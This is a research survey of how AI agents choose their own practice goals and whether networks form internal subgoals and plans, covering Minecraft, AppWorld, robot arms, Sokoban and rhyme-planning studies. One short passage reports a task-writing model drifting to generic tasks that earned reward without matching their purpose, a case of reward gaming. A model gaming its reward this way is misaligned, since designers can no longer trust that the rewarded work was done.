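Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) was an agent that used GPT-4 to set its own goals in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. GPT-4 received an overall aim, "discovering as many diverse things as possible", along with the character's belongings and surroundings and a record of earlier successes and failures. It then proposed a task, wrote code to carry it out, and checked the result. Voyager saved successful code in a library for later use. In 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents tested.

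When Wang and colleagues then replaced the self-written curriculum with tasks drawn at random from a list of 101 items, the agent found 93% fewer items. They explain that some tasks are too hard if the agent attempts them out of order. A curriculum written by people also did worse, but it was a list of ten steps towards mining a diamond. The experiment measured how many different items the agent found, so a list aimed at one item was bound to do badly. The experiment shows that order matters. To test fairly whether the agent had to choose the order itself, the researchers would have needed a broad human-written list that put easy items before hard ones.

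Wang and colleagues also tested Voyager on four assigned tasks, such as making a compass, in a new world. With its library, it succeeded in all 12 trials, taking about 19 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 but took about 30 rounds. GPT-4, the model Voyager uses, already contained a lot of information about Minecraft, and the self-chosen practice mostly made the agent faster.

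### Language models that write their own training tasks

Voyager's practice never changed GPT-4 itself. In newer systems, a model writes tasks and then trains on them. The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, describe, writes small programming puzzles. In one type, it proposes a program and an input, a computer runs the program to get the correct output, and the model then tries to predict that output. The same model proposes and solves. If its average success rate on a puzzle is p, it earns a reward for proposing the puzzle of

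1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise.

A puzzle that the model solves in one of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. This rewards difficulty as an easily computed proxy for the learning progress that MAGELLAN estimates.

The trained model averaged 1.8 percentage points higher across mathematics and coding than the best earlier models of its kind, which had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Other differences between the models could explain a gap that small. The result still makes it hard to argue that people must write the practice problems, at least when a computer can check the answers. However, people chose the three types of puzzle, and the model had already learned from human text.

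*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes training agents for settings such as AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, where a model can't easily tell in advance which tasks are possible. One agent, the task-writer, therefore explores the apps first, then declares a task and completes it, saving checkpoints along the way. A second agent, the solver, then attempts the same task from the same starting point and earns partial reward for each checkpoint it reaches, even if it fails overall.

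The checkpoints matter because the training method learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If the solver has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, all eight attempts will fail about 66% of the time. Without partial rewards, the solver would learn nothing from those attempts.

After this training, the agent completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks. Training on human-written tasks gave a slightly better result, 62.65%, but AppWorld's creators had spent five months producing their data. The best other method that used no human-written tasks scored 7.74 points below Explorer-Zero. Training on self-written tasks first and human-written ones afterwards beat training on human-written tasks alone in all three settings tested.

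Other recent work suggests that models that write practice tasks still need guidance, and that people do much to decide what the tasks are for. In *SCOPE* (2026), a model wrote tasks based on documents. Without its designers' quality checks, it drifted towards generic tasks that were unrelated to the documents but still earned reward. Because a moderately difficult task may still teach nothing useful, *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a set of reference problems, which for coding comes from outside the system. In *SPADE* (2026), a curriculum covering six skills improved results on unfamiliar benchmarks more than one covering two. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) lists further methods that guide the task-writer with labelled examples or documents.

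Game agents can improve this way too. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that its agent, which plays in many 3D virtual worlds, improved in unfamiliar worlds using only experience it had generated itself. It still had trouble with very long tasks that required many steps of reasoning and checking. Because the improvement is measured against the agent's own earlier performance, it doesn't show whether human-written tasks would have helped as much.

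### What do language models do with no task?

All these systems use a reward or a prompt to get the model to come up with tasks. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed most of this direction. They connected a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.7 to a body on a simulated island, described it as curious and easily bored, and left 13 copies there for 30 hours each. A program prompted the assistant to continue whenever it stopped. The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented sports, ran experiments, and recorded what they learned in text files.

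Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents four assigned goals and compared them with 13 copies that had never seen the island:

- Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 newcomers.
- The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5.
- Three of them failed to throw a block onto that point from the ground, while more than half of the newcomers failed.
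- The two groups built single towers of similar height.

The agents' skills were stored in their notes. The island starts with enough blocks for only two five-block towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once that note was gone.

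The newcomers had no practice of any kind, so the comparison shows that time on the island helped, but not that free choice was the reason. Thirty hours of assigned exercises might have taught the agents more. But one discovery favours free exploration. Six agents found that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. The island's designers hadn't known this was possible, so they could hardly have set an exercise on it.

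Language models don't always choose goals that help them learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Players then took a surprise test on all six. People got 40% of their guesses right while learning and 64% in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B scored higher than people during learning but lower in the test, because they tended to stick with potions they had already worked out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much more like a person and scored almost perfectly in the test, but its 50 runs varied less from one another than people did.

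Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between learning and test scores, but asking them to act like human participants changed little. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and all five models are now old. The choice of model also mattered on the island, where Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on measures of play. Still, the potion game shows a risk for designs like Voyager, which rely on a language model to judge what is worth trying next. If the model keeps choosing what it can already do, it will learn little even with a lot of practice.

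### Can goal-setting stay in training?

Choosing its own practice goals helps an agent most when people can't list good ones. In Little-Zoo, where experts could sort the goals into five groups, their groups worked better than the agent's estimates. In AppWorld, human-written tasks still worked slightly better, but writing them took a lot of labour. On the island, people couldn't have listed everything worth learning, because they didn't know it all. In such cases, self-chosen goals cover more of what an agent could learn, which can be worthwhile even if each goal is less useful than one an expert would write.

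Once an agent has learned the skills, it often no longer needs the goal-setter. Go-Explore's final policy for *Montezuma's Revenge* has no archive and doesn't choose places to return to, yet it scored higher than the routes it learned from. Gaven and colleagues tested their agent on goals they assigned, and its progress estimator is separate from the policy. Explorer-Zero's solver never receives the checkpoints and can work without the task-writer. Designers of these systems could let the agent set goals during training, then deploy it without the goal-setter.

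Removing a component may not be enough to stop a general language model from setting its own goals. The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses the same network to propose and solve tasks, so it has no separate proposer to remove. The island agents ran on ordinary coding assistants that needed little more than a body, a memory and a program that prompted them to continue. Developers can leave out that program and give the assistant only assigned tasks, but this only controls when the model sets goals and doesn't remove its ability to set them. Cloos and colleagues recommend letting agents play only in settings built for play, with extra monitoring, and note that a car on the road shouldn't improvise.

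Confining practice to training also has a drawback if the world changes afterwards. A warehouse robot that meets a new kind of package would need people to write exercises for it, or a simulated warehouse where it could practise safely before returning to work. It might still need subgoals for its assigned jobs. When Wang and colleagues tested Voyager on assigned tasks, they no longer asked it to choose what to practise, but still had GPT-4 break each task into subgoals.

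## Have agents learned hard tasks with no subgoals built in?

Some agents have learned long tasks without being given subgoals or a component to generate them. The strongest cases are the method from the lid experiment, the Dota 2 team OpenAI Five, and DreamerV3, which collected diamonds in Minecraft. All three relied on something else to make their tasks learnable.

### Learning what leads where

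The lid robot used contrastive reinforcement learning, which needs no reward. It trains a critic to score how strongly an action predicts a given later state. The score is φ(s, a)·ψ(s_f), where φ turns the current state s and action a into a list of numbers, ψ does the same for a future state s_f, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results.

To train the critic, the program picks a moment from the agent's past attempts and a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. It mixes this state with others drawn at random from the stored experience, and the critic learns to pick out the one that really followed. It does so by maximising

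log [ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(s₁)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(s, a)·ψ(sⱼ)) ]

where s₁ is the true later state and the sum covers all the candidates, including s₁. Suppose there are three candidates, and the true one scores 2 while the others score 0. The fraction is then about 7.4/9.4, or 0.79. Training pushes it towards 1 by raising the true state's score and lowering the others.

A well-trained critic's score is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the agent is to reach a state after this action and how often it reaches that state in general. A score of 1.1 means the agent is about three times as likely as usual to reach the state. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for whatever goal it receives.

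Earlier versions of the method collected experience by pursuing a range of goals that people supplied. Liu and colleagues changed only this part:

1. The agent makes an attempt with the final, hard goal as its target, however little it can do so far.
2. The program stores the attempt.
3. The critic and the policy train on the stored experience, and the agent tries again.

### Four tasks and one goal each

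Liu and colleagues tested whether agents could learn hard tasks with no subgoals built in, using three robot-arm tasks and a maze. They first checked that random actions would not solve these tasks, taking 75 million random steps in each arm task and 40 million in the maze.

| Task | Random attempts, all failures | Average attempts before the single-goal agent's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
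| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with human-chosen goals that ranged from easy to hard. Training on the single hard goal gave considerably higher success rates on all four tasks. It also outperformed RIS, which trains its policy with imagined subgoals and reached the goal only in the maze. But RIS is only one of many subgoal methods, and it uses a different underlying learning algorithm, so its failure is weak evidence about subgoals in general.

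The agents that moved the block and the peg learned skills in the same order as the lid robot: reaching, then pushing, then picking up. This is partly because an arm can't push a block it can't reach. Agents trained separately also found different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another lifted it and gently put it down. Once an agent was succeeding regularly, it explored less.

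### The other goals in training

The policy also trains on goals the agent wasn't aiming at. If the agent tries to close the box and knocks the lid onto the table, that attempt is still a good example of how to get a lid onto a table. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) classes contrastive reinforcement learning as a "many-goals" method for a related reason: each update contrasts a state the agent reached with many random ones.

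Liu and colleagues tested whether the method works because the policy specialises in one task. When they trained the policy only on the hard goal, performance dropped, which counts against that explanation.

The method therefore removes the step of choosing intermediate targets, but the agent still gets practice at reaching them. The finished policy still takes a target as input, so a user could probably ask the lid robot to put its gripper around the lid. An engineer who wanted an agent that can't pursue intermediate states would need a different method.

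### Why does the agent explore?

Before the first success, the critic's training data has no examples of the goal following an action, so its scores for the goal are guesses. These guesses still work for training a policy, although Liu and colleagues expected them to be useless. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* offers an explanation.

After training, φ(s, a) is roughly the average of ψ over the states that tend to follow, so choosing the action with the highest score takes the agent towards states whose ψ resembles the goal's. At first, all states have nearly the same ψ, so they all resemble the goal. As the agent visits a region without finding the goal, the critic learns to tell the states there apart. Anything their ψ values all share with the goal's doesn't help distinguish them, so training removes it and the region stops resembling the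 goal. The agent then explores elsewhere. When it finally reaches the goal, the states along its route come to resemble the goal, and it can follow the same route again.

The researchers tested this by editing the representations. In a four-room maze, they made one patch of floor look like the goal to the agent. The agent often detoured to the patch, even on runs where it later reached the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided that room and found other routes.

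A version without neural networks, which stored a short list of numbers for each state in a table, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A version that stored a separate similarity score for every pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration seems to come from describing states compactly, which forces them to share features, and not from neural networks as such.

The paper describes the result as a "curriculum of subgoals", but these targets don't quite fit the definition of a subgoal. The agent goes to an unexplored corner because its critic wrongly rates the corner as similar to the goal, not because going there would help it reach the goal. R-MAX makes a similar error when it assigns the maximum reward to an untried action. The corner is better described as a mistaken guess about where the goal is.

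This way of exploring can also fail. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze, it appeared to head for the goal, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored.

### Teams in StarCraft

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) extended the method to teams of units in simulated StarCraft battles. Every unit runs the same policy on what it can observe, and the shared goal is to bring the enemies' total health to zero. They compared the method with two common ones that learned from a reward for winning. It was the only one of the three to win at all on four of five standard battles, and on the fifth it won about three times as often as the better of the other two.

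The researchers also tested MASER and LAGMA, which break the task into subgoals, on one battle. After 5 million steps, the contrastive team was winning 60% of the time, while MASER and LAGMA almost never won. The contrastive team's units at first ran away to the edge of the map, then learned to stand still and shoot. They tried several strategies before their first victory.

The comparison isn't entirely even. MASER and LAGMA were originally tested with extra rewards for defeating individual enemies, which Nimonkar and colleagues removed. Although they report that their method isn't overly sensitive to how they describe the goal, the description used here measures progress, which may also have helped the contrastive team. If a lost battle reduces total enemy health from 100 to 60, the team can learn which actions lead to 60, whereas a method trained only on wins and losses learns only that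 it lost.

### Deeper networks

Reinforcement learning networks usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. These agents pursued a range of goals, so the results concern learning without a subgoal generator, not exploring with a single goal.

Deepening the agents' networks from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time they spent near the goal by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long ant mazes, and by more than 50 on some humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the target, while one with 16 layers walked there. With 256 layers, a humanoid learned to vault over a wall in its maze.

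A deeper network can partly replace a subgoal. In one maze, an ant has to walk away from the goal at first to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic seemed to score states by their straight-line distance to the goal, which would send the ant into the wall. The 64-layer critic had learned the layout, and its scores rose along the path around the wall, so an ant that follows them doesn't need a separate subgoal of reaching the corner first.

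In another test, Wang and colleagues trained agents only on journeys of up to 3 units, then gave them longer ones. Agents with 4 layers completed only the easiest of these, which were 4 units long. Agents with 64 layers sometimes completed the hardest, which required combining short journeys they had practised into a longer one they hadn't.

To find out whether depth improved exploration or learning, the researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third agent. The deep network learned much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth therefore helped the agents find useful experience and learn from it. In preliminary tests on fixed recordings, where an agent can't explore, extra depth brought little benefit.

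### Towers of cubes

Even the deep contrastive agents had trouble with very long tasks, possibly for reasons other than their lack of subgoals. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) partly blame the contrastive objective, which pushes representations apart even when the states are similar. Their replacement, which also has no built-in subgoals, learns to predict when the agent will reach the goal and stay there for several steps. It matched deep contrastive agents on robot-arm tasks and did 2 to 8 times better on long walking tasks that required stability.

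Building with cubes is a harder test. In *BuilderBench* (2025), Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained seven algorithms from scratch to build structures from up to four cubes. As the structures became more complex and used more cubes, every algorithm's success rate fell to zero.

In October 2026, Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, reported much better results with a contrastive agent that does generate subgoals. Their method, C-Slerp, represents each state as a point on a sphere and learns a rotation R that stands for a typical jump forward in time. It estimates how many jumps separate the current state s from the goal g by looking for the K that gives a high value of

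ψ(s)·R^(K+1)ψ(g)

K is the number of intermediate targets, or waypoints. For example, if each jump covers 30 degrees and the goal is 90 degrees away, the agent needs three jumps, so it places two waypoints, at 30 and 60 degrees. It then heads for the farthest waypoint that the critic rates as reachable, and replans after a fixed number of steps. A formula generates the waypoints, so the agent has no separate network for choosing them.

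C-Slerp and ordinary contrastive learning did about equally well on towers of two cubes, but C-Slerp's lead grew as the towers got taller. It learned to stack five cubes with a gripper, which none of the five other methods managed. When it could apply forces directly to the cubes, it built towers of eight. It also outperformed the other methods in two ant mazes where the agent had a single distant goal throughout training, the setting in which flat contrastive learning had looked strongest.

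The agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower when Park and colleagues removed the waypoints or kept their number fixed. Having subgoals wasn't enough, because the agent also had to adjust how many it used as the work advanced.

This is the best evidence so far that flat contrastive learning reaches a limit on long building tasks and that self-generated subgoals can extend that limit. But the test removed waypoints during both training and evaluation. Training a flat agent on C-Slerp's experience, as the shadow agent was trained on HIRO's, would show whether waypoints are still useful once the agent has learned to build.

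### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Games can last up to an hour and involve thousands of decisions. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) notes that neither this system nor AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, used hierarchical reinforcement learning; both chose basic actions directly.

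In 2018, the OpenAI researchers who built the system wrote that they, like others in the field, had generally believed such long horizons would require new advances, such as hierarchical methods. They concluded that they had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when run at a large enough scale and with a reasonable way of exploring.

The designers used shaped rewards, which are extra rewards for events that usually help, such as gaining gold or destroying a tower. These rewards provided much of what a hierarchy might have, because they came sooner than victory and so were discounted less. If the discount factor γ is 0.999, a victory 5,000 decisions away counts for less than 1% of its value, while a tower that falls in 300 decisions counts for 74%. The designers had in effect chosen intermediate results for the agents to value, although the agents had to work out when to pursue each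 one.

The agents also played against copies of themselves, which helped because their opponents improved as they did. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this self-play as a way to generate a curriculum automatically. One side also wins every game, so even an untrained Dota 2 agent can learn from victories straight away, whereas the lid robot needed about 3,200 attempts on average to succeed once.

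Training OpenAI Five also took thousands of graphics processors running for several months, and hand-written rules handled certain decisions, such as which items to buy. The system shows that a flat policy can play a very long game at the highest level, but not that such a policy could have learned the game from wins and losses alone or with an ordinary amount of experience.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

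*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2025. DreamerV3 learns a world model and practises on its predictions, as Hafner's earlier agent Director does, but it lacks the manager that sets Director's targets.

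To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe, and so on. DreamerV3 received a reward the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in a game, from the first log to the diamond. Suppose an agent that has one item gets the next by luck in one game out of 100. It would get all 12 by luck in about one game out of 10^24. If it learns from each reward to get that item reliably before it moves on, it needs only about 1,200 tries in total.

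DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds without human recordings, but people chose the milestones, which are the same steps a player would use as subgoals. The description in *TransDreamerV3* (2025) of DreamerV3 finding diamonds "without any human guidance" is therefore only partly true. However, DreamerV3's policy never receives an instruction such as "now get iron". The milestones affect what it learns, and it can play without them afterwards.

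*TransDreamerV3* points out that DreamerV3 also finds diamonds only occasionally, possibly because its long-term memory is limited. A successor, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings of human players. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how a sequence of prompts guides it through intermediate tasks toward diamonds. In that system, people supply subgoals during play too.

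### Flat designs and hidden subgoals

These agents show that built-in machinery for generating subgoals isn't always necessary, even for some very long tasks. The trained agents may still have subgoals, because a flat design means only that the designers included no component for them. Training can reward a network for working out intermediate steps whether or not the designers intended it. A contrastive policy has been trained to reach many intermediate states, and representing the next milestone would probably help an agent that learned from milestone rewards.

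There is weak evidence that OpenAI Five learned to form plans. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* trained decoders to read the system's internal state, and these could predict which objectives a team would later take. The predictions became more accurate, and worked further ahead, as training went on. We would expect this if the agents were forming plans, but the internal state might also contain clues about the future that the agents never used to choose an action.

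## Do agents form subgoals that nobody built in?

Decoders like those used on OpenAI Five can't show whether an agent acts on what they read, but the three-step test that Bush and colleagues applied to a Sokoban agent can. Suppose an agent has to fetch a key before it can open a door:

1. Train a probe to read "heading for the key" from the network's activity.
2. Watch when this reading appears. If it reflects a subgoal, it should appear before the agent sets off, and it should change if someone moves the key.
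3. Alter the activity so that the probe reads "heading for the window", and see whether the agent goes to the window.

If the agent fetches the key anyway, the probe was probably reading something that the agent doesn't act on.

### Why a probe alone proves little

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to planning. A complex enough probe may compute the plan itself from other information in the network. The output may also be easy to predict. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, though writing the sequence takes no planning.

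A network can also contain information about a real plan in a place where it never uses that information. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested language models on completing rhyming couplets, where a first line ending in "fright" might be followed by one ending in "night". In the largest model from each of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, about eight words or word fragments before the model wrote it. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two switched only when Ma and Rui changed the activity at the last word of the first line. Both models had information about the rhyme at the line break, but they seem to have used the information at "fright" instead.

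### A flat agent that plans in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained their Sokoban agent on 250 million moves. Its design includes no planner and no component for subgoals, but it has a memory with three layers, each matching the eight-by-eight board. The agent updates this memory three times before every move.

For each square, the probes predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto it and of the next push of a box off it, or "never" if there would be no such step or push. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that a layer stored for that square, so it had little capacity to compute a route itself.

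The decoded routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met, often several at a time. The agent also revised them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut it off from another box. A few updates later, it had replaced this with a longer route. In another level, it planned routes for two boxes to the same target, then redirected one because the other could reach no other target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the extra updates brought the decoded plans closer to what it eventually did.

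To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. A trained probe has a list of weights w for each possible answer, and adding these weights to the stored numbers g for a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly:

g′ = g + w

The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with weights from untrained probes. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each type.

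| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits worked far more often than the controls, although the controls' success rate varied a lot between untrained probes. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer and strongest for those in the third.

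*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how another Sokoban network plans. This network was also trained without an explicit model of the game. Particular parts of its memory store the direction in which it will push a box from each square. The connections between these parts extend a route forward from a box or backward from a target. An obstacle produces a negative value that travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. The network learned this form of backtracking in training, without anyone programming it.

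### Is a planned route a subgoal?

The squares along a route don't seem to be subgoals, since the agent drops them as soon as it finds a better way to the target.

The end of the route is a better candidate for a subgoal. Getting a particular box onto a particular target matters because it helps to fill all four targets. The puzzle supplies the targets, but nobody tells the agent which box should go where. When the agent redirected one box because another needed its target, it changed an intermediate result for the sake of the whole level, as we would expect if that result were a subgoal.

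Bush and colleagues also showed the network boards with no agent on them, and it still planned routes between boxes and targets. When new walls appeared partway through a level and blocked an obvious route, it could plan a different one. This suggests that the destination guides the search and the route is only a means of reaching it.

However, the edits changed the route the agent or a box took, not which target a box was meant for. The evidence for a subgoal would be stronger if researchers assigned a box to a different target and the agent then rearranged its plans for the other boxes to fit.

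Sokoban may also be unusually favourable to planning, because its rules are exact, one careless push can ruin a level, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Subgoals learned from experts

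The Sokoban agent learned from reward. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that a network can also pick up subgoals by learning to predict what someone else will do.

The experts' tasks took place on a grid of coloured locations and were built from a set of four subgoals. Each subgoal was a fixed pair of colours to visit one after the other, and visiting a wrong colour ended the attempt. The training tasks had three subgoals in a row, while the test task had six. In a second version, a simulated four-legged robot had a similar task, which it had to do by controlling its joints.

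The network learned to predict the expert's next action and next observation. Probes decoded the expert's current subgoal from the network's activity with greater confidence as the network processed more of the expert's movements.

The earlier steering experiment with this network relied on subgoal labels and on researchers who switched the adjustments on in the right order. To do without both, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to adjust its activity. The metacontroller describes each adjustment with a short code z, and a switch β determines when the code changes:

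z_t = β_t·(new code) + (1 − β_t)·z_{t−1}

The old adjustment continues when β is near 0 and is replaced by a new one when β is near 1. During this stage, the metacontroller received the whole recording, including what the expert did later. It was trained to help the frozen network predict the expert's actions, but a penalty limited how much information it could pass on. It learned to keep the same code for long stretches and to change it almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, even though nobody had marked those moments in the recordings.

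This worked only with a frozen network. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, much like an option in the option-critic that takes over the whole task.

In the last stage, which Kobayashi and colleagues call internal reinforcement learning, a new policy learns to choose the codes using only past information. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence and nothing otherwise. The original network still picks every movement, but it is now part of the new policy's environment.

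For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the original network directly with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. Sampling one action at a time, the network had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing the test task, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. It failed even after a million attempts, while internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate. Choosing codes instead of individual actions makes a chance success more likely. If each code reliably produced one of the four subgoals, an agent choosing codes at random would get six subgoals in the right order about once in 4^6 = 4,096 attempts.

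Better exploration was only part of the explanation. A version that chose a new code at every step also started with a fairly high success rate, but it did not improve. It had to learn which of its many choices had led to the reward, whereas the full system made only a few choices per attempt.

The experts in the training data were already pursuing subgoals, and inferring an expert's current subgoal is a good way to predict its next move. The experiment therefore shows that a network can absorb subgoals from behaviour, but not that it would invent them. At first, the network's subgoal is only an estimate of the expert's. When the network acts, its movements depend on that estimate, so the estimate starts to work as the network's own subgoal.

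The complete system isn't flat either, since people designed the metacontroller to add a higher level. The subgoals that nobody built in are those in the original network. Language models might acquire subgoals in a similar way, because human writing often describes people working towards intermediate results. But Kobayashi and colleagues tested only small networks on simple tasks, and they say their method still needs testing at a larger scale.

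### Rhymes that a model plans in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how the model got there, the researchers trained an easier-to-read replacement for part of the network, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the real model, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the model had been writing towards "rabbit" from early in the line. The researchers also inserted "rabbit"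 or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

The planned word is a clearer example of a subgoal than the Sokoban routes. Ending on "rabbit" serves the further goal of completing the couplet, and the model chooses earlier words that lead to it. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model didn't plan or the method missed the plan. They say their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

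### When do language models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen split planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes a model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. They looked for both in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

A simple case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an", the model has to use information about a word it hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" reliably. Features for words like "accountant" were active before the model chose the article, and switching them off made the models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening them often made a model write "an" when it would otherwise have written "a".

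The same models did little backward planning when writing couplets. They typically began the second line without preparing for its end, then used the first line's rhyme when they got close. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the two largest models towards a new rhyme, the last word matched it about 40% of the time. But the earlier words in the steered line made the new rhyme no easier to reach than those in the original line did.

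In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. Altering the activity at a single position near the end of the first line changed the rhyme in the second line and often the words leading up to it. When steered towards "-ight", one model replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

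Maar and colleagues also removed the last word from lines the models had written, hid the first line, and asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, disagree. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nothing in the network met their criteria for planning "habit" in advance. The features that produced it had an effect only when the model reached the last word.

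When the same model wrote short programs, it planned some parts and improvised others. In one program that sorted a list of pairs by their second item, the model added a comma after the list's name because it was already preparing to write the number that selects the second item. When the researchers suppressed that number, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The version without instruction training also planned, but less effectively, so this training seems to refine an existing ability.

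These studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Maar and colleagues often got their results by altering the activity at the rhyming word. This may change the cue that a model looks back at later, so a new rhyme at the end of the line doesn't by itself rule out improvisation. Their results for the earlier words are better evidence of planning, although a first line that ends in "light" might lead to a second line about night only because the subjects are related. It seems likely that the coming rhyme has some influence on the line in many small models, while fewer models choose a specific word and write towards it.

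Planning also became stronger with model size in Hanna and Ameisen's study, and all of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to improve their predictions. During ordinary training, the text always supplies the correct next word, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" still sees "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model that learns from its own output by reinforcement learning has to continue from its mistakes, so it may benefit more from planning.

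Arghal and colleagues found signs of plans in a language model acting as an agent on their small grids. Using probes, they could read parts of a longer plan from the model's internal activity before it wrote out any reasoning. After it had written its reasoning, the activity mostly reflected the next move. This evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the model followed the earlier plan.

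### Must a general agent have a world model?

All these results concern particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about every agent that meets certain conditions, regardless of its training or design.

They consider an agent that can carry out many different goals, each of which may involve up to n steps in a set order. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of them, it can always get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Under these conditions, someone who can only observe what the agent chooses can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error in the estimate P̂ is limited by

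|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

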